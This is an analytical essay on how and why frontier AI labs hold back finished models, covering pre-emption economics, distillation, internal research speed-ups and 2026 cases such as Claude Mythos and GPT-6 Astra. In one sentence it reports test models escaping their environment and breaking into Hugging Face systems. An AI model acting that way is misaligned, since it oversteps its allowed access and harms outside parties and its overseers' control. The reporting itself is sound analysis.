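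The 24-week figure also leaves out competition between labs. It is five and a half months, longer than the second lab has usually needed to catch up, and a rival's unrestricted model would end most of the defenders' advantage. A lab that used the figure without allowing for rivals would probably plan to wait too long.

The safety benefit of withholding can even be negative. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable capability. If skilled attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, restricting the model gives the attackers an advantage. The paper adds that this alone does not justify release, since release also helps opportunistic attackers and some of the damage may be irreversible. Giving selected defenders early access reduces the problem but leaves out the rest.

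A lab's calculation may also omit harms that matter to everyone else. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a race to build artificial general intelligence and finds that a catastrophe that would harm all competitors equally has no effect on when they deploy. Each would suffer the same loss whether it moved first or second, so the loss cancels out when it compares the two options. If this is right, a lab could fear a disaster and still release its model on the same date as it would have without that fear. The result would not hold for harms that fall mainly on the lab responsible, such as lawsuits or a damaged reputation.

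### Several rivals at once

One rival is enough to end the exclusive window, so each additional rival shortens the expected wait. Suppose there are three rivals, each six months away on average, and their releases are independent and equally likely at any time (exponential arrival). Their combined rate is three releases per six months, so the first arrives after two months on average. The chance of a release within the first month is 39%, compared with 15% for a single rival.

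The best release date also comes earlier when there are more rivals. In the $10 billion example, the risk from a single rival rose by two percentage points a month, so the leader could wait five months before it reached 10%. With three such rivals, the combined risk would rise by about six points a month and reach 10% after 1.7 months.

Assuming exponential arrival times overstates the risk of a rival catching up in the early weeks, because it allows a rival that has only just started to finish the next day. If each of the three rivals instead needs at least three months for a training run and then another three on average, each still takes six months on average, but the first arrives after an average of four months instead of two.

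It is also unrealistic to assume that rivals progress independently. The labs buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so a shortage or a new idea affects several of them together. Their releases often come close together. Google and Anthropic each took more than seven months to match OpenAI's o3, then did so within six days of each other. If three rivals averaging six months each always finished at the same time, the first would take six months on average, as long as a single rival would. The true figure for three such rivals is probably between two and six months.

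Labs may also release sooner because a competitor has just released a model. This means the second and third rivals release sooner after the first, but it doesn't change when the first rival releases its model. A leader overtaken by one rival may therefore soon be behind several.

### Holding the model until a rival moves

A leader with a finished model could avoid most of this risk by keeping it ready and releasing it within days of a rival's model, which would give customers little time to leave. OpenAI took four months to lose one in eight of its business customers, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra only eight days after Claude Fable 5.2, too soon to have trained Astra in response.

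K is smaller if the leader can respond quickly to a rival's release. Suppose each month in second place costs the leader $2.5 billion, so that the $10 billion loss in the example represents four months without a response. A leader that could respond in two months would lose $5 billion and could wait ten months before releasing instead of five. If it could respond in a week, it would lose about $0.6 billion. That is less than the $1 billion it gains from a month of waiting, so it should hold the model until a rival releases one, however likely that is. The model could then stay internal for the whole exclusive window plus the week needed to respond.

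Few labs could be sure of releasing a withheld model within a week of a rival's release, because a finished model still needs safeguards against misuse before it can be sold, and the lab has to test them on the final version. OpenAI held GPT-4 for six months and used the time for safety research, risk assessment and further development. A lab can do this work while it waits, but once the safeguards are ready, it has lost one of its main reasons for waiting. A lab that is holding a model back because it is unsafe to sell will be the least able to respond quickly to a rival.

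Serving capacity is another constraint. A popular model needs many chips, and the leader is probably using its spare ones for research. It could keep some idle, at considerable expense, or move them from research to customers on the day of release, which would slow the research that made holding the model worthwhile. Some chips would free up as customers left the older model, but a larger model needs more computing power per answer. Anthropic was short of chips in early 2026, even before it had Fable 5 to sell.

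Approvals from governments and large customers may take longest, because the lab does not control them. The lab could seek some in advance, but it would then reveal to others that the model exists.

Waiting for a rival therefore helps most when a lab is holding a safe, well-tested model for its research value and has spare chips. Such a lab could hold the model for the full exclusive window. A leader that needed three months to prepare would take much the same risk as in the original example.

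### What the economics of pre-emption adds

Economists have studied similar decisions since the early 1980s, mostly for patents and new production technology. The central result comes from *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985), which models two identical firms that can each adopt a technology that becomes cheaper over time. The firm that adopts first earns more until the other follows. Neither can commit to a date, and each immediately sees what the other does.

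A simplified example shows why two competing labs release early. Each has a finished model that improves with further preparation. Releasing first is worth $4 billion at the start and $1 billion more with each month of preparation, up to $10 billion at month 6. Releasing second is worth $7 billion at any time. A lab with no competitor would wait until month 6. But if one lab plans to do that, the other can release a few days earlier and make nearly $10 billion instead of $7 billion. Expecting this, the first lab plans an even earlier release. The labs keep moving their dates up until month 3, when releasing first is also worth $7 billion and neither gains by going first.

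The fear of being second has halved the wait and removed all the advantage of being first. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) describes the original result, in which the first firm enters much earlier than a monopolist would.

While its rivals are still training their models, nobody can undercut the leader. From month L, when a rival also has a finished model, each lab has a reason to release before the other, so the rival's own delay, r, is likely to be short. In the opening example, a leader that counted on a window of six months would be relying on the rival to wait two months after finishing its model, so it would be safer to count on four months.

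Fudenberg and Tirole also found an exception in which both firms may wait and adopt late together, to the benefit of both, because there is little to gain by moving first. Labs that could respond to each other's releases within days would be close to this case, since the first to release would be alone in the market only briefly. Fudenberg and Tirole also showed that with more than two firms, competition does not generally remove the whole first-mover advantage, so the two-lab result may overstate how much of that advantage competition removes in today's market.

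#### How secrecy affects the wait

Labs cannot fully see each other's progress. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that improve an invention in secret and decide when to patent it. Each firm can see only whether the other has patented yet. As time passes, the other firm has probably made more progress and is more likely to patent soon, so each firm becomes willing to patent less valuable results.

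Secrecy still makes the firms wait longer than they would if they could see each other's progress. When progress is public, a firm whose rival is about to patent does best to patent at the same moment. Both firms know this, so they become willing to patent early. When progress is private, neither knows how close the other is, and the pressure to patent builds more slowly. This suggests that leaks about a rival's unreleased AI model would shorten how long the leader holds its own model back, even if the rival's progress were unchanged.

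A larger reward for being first does not always lead to an earlier release. Hopenhayn and Squintani found that stronger patent rights can delay disclosure, because they raise the value of further improvements as well as of what a firm already has. This happens when research is expensive compared with product development, as it may be for AI.

A patent race ends when one firm patents, but an AI lab that comes second can still sell its model. An AI lab therefore probably loses less by coming second, and so has less pressure to move early.

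Secrecy can make labs more patient about releasing a finished model but less willing to slow work on the next one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that might slow their research to avoid a disaster. If rivals can see new capabilities only after deployment, a firm can speed up unnoticed and build a larger lead before the other responds. A longer lag before deployment therefore makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

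#### Whether the faster lab waits longer

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) studies the problem closest to that of a lab holding a finished model. Researchers make breakthroughs privately and decide how long to develop them before publishing. Waiting improves the work but risks losing the credit to someone else. Bobtcheff and colleagues found that when researchers differ in ability, those who make breakthroughs faster also develop them for longer. This fits the exclusive window, since a lab that is usually well ahead has more months to prepare before a rival is likely to appear.

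The danger can fall as well as rise from month to month. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, considered two competitors that each enter at a secret, random time and reveal themselves only by moving. They found that the intensity of competition does not simply rise or fall over time. A leader might likewise face high risk around the date when it expects a rival's next model, then lower risk if no model appears, since the rival's training run may have failed. In that case, the formula could favour waiting through the dangerous month instead of releasing just before it, a result that a steadily rising λ would not capture.

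#### Evidence from other industries

There is some evidence that firms move early because of rivals. Hoppe cites a study of American daily newspapers deciding whether to buy offset printing presses between 1964 and 1967. In towns where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press, because it had no competitor to pre-empt and could wait.

Being first was often less valuable than firms might have expected. Hoppe also cites research on 50 markets in which almost half of the pioneers failed and later entrants did better on average. Later entrants can learn from the pioneer's mistakes and offer a better product. AI labs can do the same by studying a competitor's release and, in some cases, distilling it. If these advantages are large, K is smaller than the loss of customers alone would suggest, and a leader could hold its model back for longer.

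## How withholding a model changes the gap itself

The published gaps were measured in years when leaders sold access to most of the models they built. Rivals could buy access to each new model, test it and train on its answers. A leader that stopped selling access would deny rivals this help while its own researchers kept using the model. Both changes could lengthen its lead, so if it relied on the typical 3.3-month gap between the leader and the second lab, it might underestimate how long it could withhold a model.

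### How followers catch up

Cloutier and colleagues write that after a breakthrough, other labs identify the key advances, reverse-engineer them and build them into their own models. They can do this without seeing all of a model's output. OpenAI hid the reasoning text of its o1 models from users by default, yet DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview in a little over four months. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting the hidden text, so nobody outside the two companies can tell how much of R1 came from copying.

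Withholding a model cuts off only some of the ways in which rivals catch up.

| What helps a rival | Effect of withholding the new model |
|---|---|
| Distilling the new model | Stops, unless someone with access passes on its outputs |
| Testing the new model to learn how it works | Stops |
| Using the new model to do research | Stops |
| Distilling the leader's older models | Continues while they are on sale |
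| Knowing that the advance is possible | Stops only if the model stays secret |
| Reading research papers | No direct effect |
| Hiring the leader's staff | No direct effect |
| The rival's own computing power | No effect |

Labs often publicise models they are not selling. In September 2026, days after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, the Navier-Stokes problem. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" and about 10,000 agents working at once. Rivals therefore knew that a better model was possible and had some idea of how OpenAI used it. Employees also talk about unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe models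 that neither company had released.

Labs guard their methods more closely than their models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic was selling its models at the time, so a lab can keep its methods secret without withholding its models. Withholding a model also doesn't stop an engineer from taking the lab's methods to a new job.

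### How much distillation contributes

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic called this a threat to national security. An analysis from Fudan University describes a later White House memo as a response to the controversy.

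Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. By comparison, the developers of Olmo 3, an openly published American model, used 20 billion tokens of example answers to train it. The Chinese labs therefore collected enough to improve a model noticeably, although DeepSeek's share was negligible.

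Interconnects nonetheless doubts that distillation was crucial, or that anyone could easily measure how many months of lag it removed. Using one model's answers to improve another is a research problem in itself, and some models' answers unexpectedly make the second model worse. Labs also get more of their progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. The model being trained has to make these attempts itself, so a rival's outputs cannot replace them or the chips they require.

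Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argued in August that distillation was losing importance for this reason. In *How distillation is used today* (Lambert, 2026), he judged that Claude Fable 5 had probably contributed nothing to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, because both came out so soon after it. Distillation should help most when a lab enters a new field, such as research-level physics, and needs a first set of good answers. Lambert added that the best model to distill from is often a smaller one rather than the strongest. If so, a leader that withheld only its strongest model would still be selling models that rivals could usefully distill.

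Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese labs and concluded that a lab's need to distil depends on its access to data. Independent labs such as Moonshot and DeepSeek distil because they lack good data and China has no developed industry selling it. Labs inside large companies, such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, can use their parents' data. Xu expected delayed or restricted American releases to set the independent labs back temporarily and to matter less to labs inside large companies.

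Neither Anthropic nor Lambert has estimated how many months distillation saves. Both have an interest in the answer, because Anthropic competes with the labs it accused and Lambert helps build open models that learn from other models' outputs. But the accusations concern developers that usually match the leader later than the second closed lab does. Suppose an open-weight developer needs six months to match a leader and would need seven without access to the leader's newest model. Withholding that model would delay the developer by a month, but a closed rival that did not rely on distillation would still match the leader after 3.3 months.

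### Using the leader's model to build the next one

A rival can also use a released model for engineering or research. Parker Whitfill, who studies the economics of AI, has raised this as an objection to the idea that self-improving AI would secure the leader's position. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, then releases GPT-8. A fast follower could use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without having paid to develop the earlier models. OpenAI could then lose its lead by releasing GPT-8.

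Liberty cites a New York Times report that Meta, which trains competing models, was already spending billions of dollars a year on Claude. However, a follower that buys GPT-8 only gets the same tool as the leader, which has already used it for months and also has whatever it has built since. To take the lead, the follower would also need more computing power, better ideas or a more effective way of using the model.

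A leader can reduce the risk without fully withholding the model. It could train the public version to refuse to do advanced AI research, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested, or limit how much of the model's work outsiders can buy. But much of AI research is ordinary programming, and a lab whose model refused to do it would lose many of its best customers.

### What internal use has done for research

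Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that internal deployment would create a "winner takes all" dynamic. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers. A model that does part of their job helps the lab build a better model, which can do more of it. The company furthest ahead has the best model for this work, so it would be the most able to extend its lead.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available. He said productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI moved some plans forward by six months, from mid-2027 to its 2026 developer conference. This was one manager's impression, and it concerned only the shipping dates of some plans, so it does not mean that OpenAI gained six months on Anthropic. OpenAI also says that its staff had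 Astra for only weeks before launch.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. These figures show how much work agents were doing, but not how much they improved OpenAI's models. Computing power had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments anyway, and OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than such activity.

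Success at real research tasks is more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that by October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, so a project that needs both will still have to wait for people.

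Staff surveys are weaker evidence. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for relying on one, citing the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. People also judge their own speed badly. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

The best public evidence on results comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, for which METR staff reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews over eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's pace of model improvement has increased by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, measured on the company's own version of the ECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models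 gave 1.4.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. By that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up on messier work could be smaller.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. It said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

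### How much a lead can grow

These figures compare a lab with its own past. Whether its lead is growing depends on how it compares with its rivals, which also use AI. If AI and other changes have made the leader 1.9 times as fast as before and a rival 1.5 times as fast, the leader now moves at 1.9 / 1.5 = 1.27 times the rival's pace.

Call this relative pace s, and let the lead at the start be L months of the rival's progress. After H months of internal use, the leader has made as much progress as the rival would in s × H months, while the rival has made H months of progress. The difference adds to the lead:

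new lead = L + (s − 1)H

If the lead is three months, the relative pace is 1.25 and internal use lasts four months, the new lead is 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 4 months. The table shows how a three-month lead would change at other relative paces.

| Leader's pace relative to the rival's | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 months | 2.2 months | 1.8 months |
| 1.1 | 3.4 months | 3.8 months | 4.2 months |
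| 1.25 | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 7 months | 9 months |

The formula also shows why Sottiaux's six months cannot be a gain in OpenAI's lead. Even if OpenAI's staff had used Astra for two months, they would have had to work at four times their rivals' pace to gain six months.

Faster research gives the leader more time to withhold its next model, but not the one it already has. Suppose the leader finishes model A at month 0 and the rival is three months behind. The rival matches A at month 3, however fast the leader works in the meantime. The leader finishes model B at month 4. The rival needs five months to get from A to B, so it matches B at month 8. The leader can therefore withhold B for four months before the rival matches it, compared with three for A.

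If the leader withheld A for the full four months and the rival sold its own version as soon as it was ready, the rival would be the first to sell A. Withholding A could delay the rival's version only by depriving the rival of distillation and the other help that a released model provides.

Withholding also adds less to the lead than the formula suggests, because the leader's staff would keep using A after its release. Releasing A would only let the rival use it too. Suppose access to A would raise the rival from 1.5 to 1.7 times its old pace. The leader's relative pace would fall from 1.27 to 1.12, and over four months its lead would grow by about two weeks instead of a month. On these assumed figures, withholding A for four months gains the leader about 18 days on its next model.

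The gain could become much larger if having a lead helps a lab extend it, as Stix and colleagues expect. If each month of lead made the leader one-twelfth faster than the rival, the leader would move 1.25 times as fast with a three-month lead and 1.5 times as fast with a six-month lead. A three-month lead would then grow to six months after about eight months and to a year after about 17. Liberty asks whether a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses". In this example, the lead would stay at three months if the rival also closed a twelfth of it each month by copying and hiring.

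So far, public gaps show no sign of compounding. Rivals took a median of about 91 days to match the four models that set an ECI record between February and June 2026, compared with about 104 days for the eight before them. Public gaps would miss some growth if leaders had begun holding models longer before release. Most of these models also came out before agents were doing much research on their own.

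### Why the gap between internal and public models may widen

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, predicts that leading labs may stop selling anything close to the models they use themselves. He is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. As this speeds up, he expects labs to lose more and gain less by releasing their models, and he wants a rule requiring them to release a model before using it to build the next.

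Brinton argues in *If it's not safe for the public* that if progress accelerates, the same delay in months means a larger difference in ability. He reports that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on the company's version of the ECI. That is about two months of progress at 28 points a year, twice the usual pace of the frontier. If the pace doubled again and the delay stayed the same, customers would be using models about ten points behind those inside the lab.

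Patel expects the delay to grow too. To sell a model, a lab has to build filters against misuse, design products, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for tasks its researchers do not need, such as making slides and animated videos. This work takes effort away from building the next model. Releases may also provoke the public or the government once each new model threatens more jobs, whereas private research attracts less attention.

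Patel thinks sales would matter less, because a lab would earn far more in the long run by being first to superintelligence than by selling more of today's AI. In a passage reproduced in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), he cites as evidence a leaked letter from Situational Awareness, an investment fund. By the letter's estimates, Anthropic itself accounted for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and more than 70% of its computing power went to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

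If Patel is right, a leader will eventually be able to afford to lose customers, however close its rivals are. The figures he cites partly support this. They show that Anthropic already uses most of its computing power for purposes other than serving customers, but customers still pay for much of that computing power.

### Why it may not

Rivals also have internal models. If every lab keeps its best model private for longer, the public falls further behind all of them, but the distance between the labs need not change. The leader pulls away only if its private model helps it more than the rivals' private models help them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected that Anthropic was getting a larger speed-up from its internal models than OpenAI was. A reader questioned this because they had found OpenAI's public models better at difficult engineering and mathematics. Neither view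 is easy to check without access to both companies. A lab with a slightly weaker model may also get more out of it than a rival gets from a stronger one if its staff have learned to organise thousands of agents well.

Computing power may also limit the gain. Agents can propose and program experiments faster than people, but the experiments still need chips. As a rough illustration, suppose research speed equals the square root of labour times computing power. If OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays were each as good as a human one, its labour would be 4.1 times the human level. With the same number of chips, research would go about twice as fast (√4.1). If each agent-workday were worth half a human one, research would go 1.6 times as fast.

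OpenAI expects that computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear. But according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. Computing power may therefore not hold research back soon.

Safety concerns can also limit how freely a lab uses a model it withholds. In August, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI confined work with it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement-learning work on Astra-class models fell by 59%. OpenAI moved most of that computing power to other models, but its researchers had less use of their best system. A lab that withholds a model because it is dangerous may therefore gain less from it than one that withholds it purely for research.

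Finally, sales pay for computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd describes a cycle in which revenue buys chips, and chips produce the models that bring in more revenue. He puts the combined revenue growth of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. A lab that stopped selling its models would soon have fewer chips than rivals that kept selling theirs.

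This objection is weak against withholding a single top model. If Anthropic had lost the 11.4% of business spending that Fable 5 brought in, and cut its computing power by the same proportion, its research would have slowed by only about 6% under the square-root formula. The benefit of keeping rivals away from the model could easily outweigh that slowdown.

The objection is much stronger against ending sales altogether. If 70% of Anthropic's computing power already goes to its own work, moving the remaining 30% to research would increase the computing power available for research by 43% and speed up research by about 20%. Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips, and it would need to replace about $5.7 billion a month in revenue.

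## What happened when labs held models back in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed a leading model in 2026. Anthropic also described an internal model, known only as Model 2, that it did not intend to sell. The table gives the main dates and results.

| | Claude Mythos Preview, then Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic's Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal use | 24 February | by early August | by mid-August |
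| Restricted release | 7 April | 3 September | none |
| General release | 9 June, as Fable 5 | 4 to 8 September | none planned |
| First comparable rival | GPT-5.5, 23 April | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | not known |
| Stated reason | cyberattack skills | cyberattack skills and the security of OpenAI's own systems | exploratory model |
| Commercial result | Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter | OpenAI drew level with Anthropic in business spending by late October | no sales |

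In both of the cases that ended in a release, a rival was selling something comparable before the model went on general sale.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, to get some assurance that it would not damage internal systems. Anthropic had never taken this step before. Staff received an early version on 24 February.

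In tests, Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore announced on 7 April that it would offer the model only to selected partners, for defensive work. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that more than 40 organisations received access and shared up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The company could therefore drop it if a rival threatened its sales.

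Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release models with similar abilities in six to 18 months. The article that quoted him also reported that OpenAI was finalising such a model for only a small group of companies. Sixteen days later, on 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying subscribers. Developers could buy access from 24 April, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026).

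Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 105 days after its staff began using Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, so the 105 days measure how long Anthropic kept this class of capability from the public. Staff may have had the new model for much less time. Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale, and Graham said in April that Anthropic had never formally planned to sell it.

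Fable 5 came with filters that sent sensitive cybersecurity requests and apparent distillation attempts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated that these filters would act in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to the partners who already had Mythos Preview. Most customers could therefore buy nearly all of the new model's abilities, while Anthropic still withheld the dangerous ones from them.

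### How closely GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview on 95 security puzzles at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that at the hardest level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were already on sale, scored much lower, at 52.4% and 48.6%.

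UK AISI also ran each model ten times on its simulated 32-step network attack. GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice and Mythos Preview three times. Neither model completed a separate simulated attack on an industrial control system.

Later results were less close. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the network attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack in three. GPT-5.5 completed the network attack in three of ten. The difference on the network attack is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better, because with so few attempts a difference at least that large would occur about 37% of the time even if the two models were equally good. The industrial simulation is better evidence that Anthropic had moved ahead again, because no model had finished it before.

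Outside cybersecurity, the evidence is thinner because few outsiders could test Mythos Preview. scaling01's ECI estimate would put it level with GPT-5.5 Pro, the stronger version of OpenAI's model. When Fable 5 came out in June, it was only 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, or about three weeks of progress at the usual pace. But The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 led on nearly all the benchmarks Anthropic published and that, according to the company, its lead grew on long, complex tasks. GPT-5.5 was probably close in general ability but further behind on the long programming jobs that many of Anthropic's customers wanted done.

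The length of the exclusive window depends heavily on how closely a rival has to match the leader. If GPT-5.5 counts as comparable, the window lasted 58 days, from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview, to 23 April. If a rival had to equal Fable 5's ECI score, the window lasted more than six months, until GPT-6 Astra appeared in early September. The extra four months come from a difference of less than one point on the index. The shorter figure is more useful for a lab planning a delay, since few customers would notice so small a difference.

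If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale on 7 April, the public gap would have been 16 days, equal to the shortest among the twelve ECI records since late 2024. This was bad luck but not extraordinary, since the past rate of matches, about a one-in-six chance each month, implied a 31% chance of a match within two months. Graham had forecast that a match would take at least six months, and he was better placed to judge than most outsiders.

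### What Anthropic lost by waiting

From 23 April to 9 June, OpenAI was selling a model about as capable as the one Anthropic was holding back. Anthropic's best products in those 47 days were Claude Opus 4.7 and, from 28 May, Opus 4.8. Both trailed GPT-5.5 Pro, by between four and seven ECI points. The Decoder (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 on key tests of programming and advanced mathematics, though not on every test. OpenAI was also an established alternative for Anthropic's customers, with 4 million active users of its coding tool Codex and 9 million paying business users at the time (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*).

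Yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter. Investors did not seem worried either. In late May, Anthropic closed a $65 billion funding round that reportedly valued it at $965 billion, and on 1 June it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Both happened before Fable 5 went on sale.

Anthropic might have earned more without the delay. Its second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion. If a similar model had been on sale for the nine weeks between 7 April and 9 June and had earned 11.4% of revenue in that time, matching Fable 5's later share of business spending, it would have brought in about $0.9 billion. The true loss was probably well below that, because many buyers would have switched from Opus.

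A shortage of chips may have reduced the loss further. The Decoder mentions critics who suspected that this shortage explained the slow rollout better than caution did. If they were right, Anthropic could not have served many more customers in April. The public record does not show how much each factor contributed.

In the earlier worked example, a lab lost $10 billion by releasing second. Anthropic spent nearly seven weeks in that position and, judging by its revenue, appears to have lost far less. Its older models were still good enough for most customers, and demand for AI coding was growing so fast that a lab could lose market share to a rival and still grow. A lab with weaker products or in a flat market would probably lose more.

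Anthropic also did not, or could not, end its delay as soon as OpenAI caught up. It took another 47 days because it was still preparing safeguards, which it had planned in April to try first on a less dangerous Opus model. Outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards were ready in June or whether GPT-5.5 and the planned listing hurried the release.

### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's delay began in July, when models it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not one of those models, but OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks while it secured its research systems.

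On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after new tests, the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was on hold. The run restarted on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), which also confirmed the Critical rating.

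An OpenAI spokesperson said the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). The company did not say how many. Part of the delay came from a pause in training and part from testing a model that staff were already using. Only the testing counts as holding time, because a pause in training delays the finished model itself. The pause shortens the lab's lead without giving staff anything to use in the meantime.

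Some OpenAI staff had Astra "weeks before launch" and were using it by 7 August, at least 27 days before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use them widely as coding agents. Most of the company may therefore have had a shorter period of exclusive access, the advantage that Codex chief Thibault Sottiaux prized so highly.

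OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September lasted only days. The company began with a limited set of organisations, partly because it needed to expand computing capacity, a spokesperson said, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. The US government had also reviewed the model before launch under a voluntary arrangement. Subscribers to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan began to get access on 4 September, though only in ChatGPT's Work and Codex modes. The rollout was so uneven that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "messy" and the company compensated paying users for each day they waited, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. Astra became generally available on Amazon's cloud on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on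 Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

#### What rivals were selling meanwhile

During August, OpenAI's best product was GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's was Fable 5. In OpenAI's launch table for Astra, Sol scores 60.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Fable 5 scores 62.1, so customers who stayed with OpenAI gave up little. Google, xAI and Meta were still five or six months behind.

On 1 September, two days before Astra's launch, Anthropic released Fable 5.1. The two main indices disagreed about which model was better, and Fable 5.1 reduced Astra's lead on other tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Astra scored 57.9%, 13 percentage points more than Fable 5 but only two more than Fable 5.1. If OpenAI had launched in mid-August, it could have advertised a larger lead for at least a couple of weeks.

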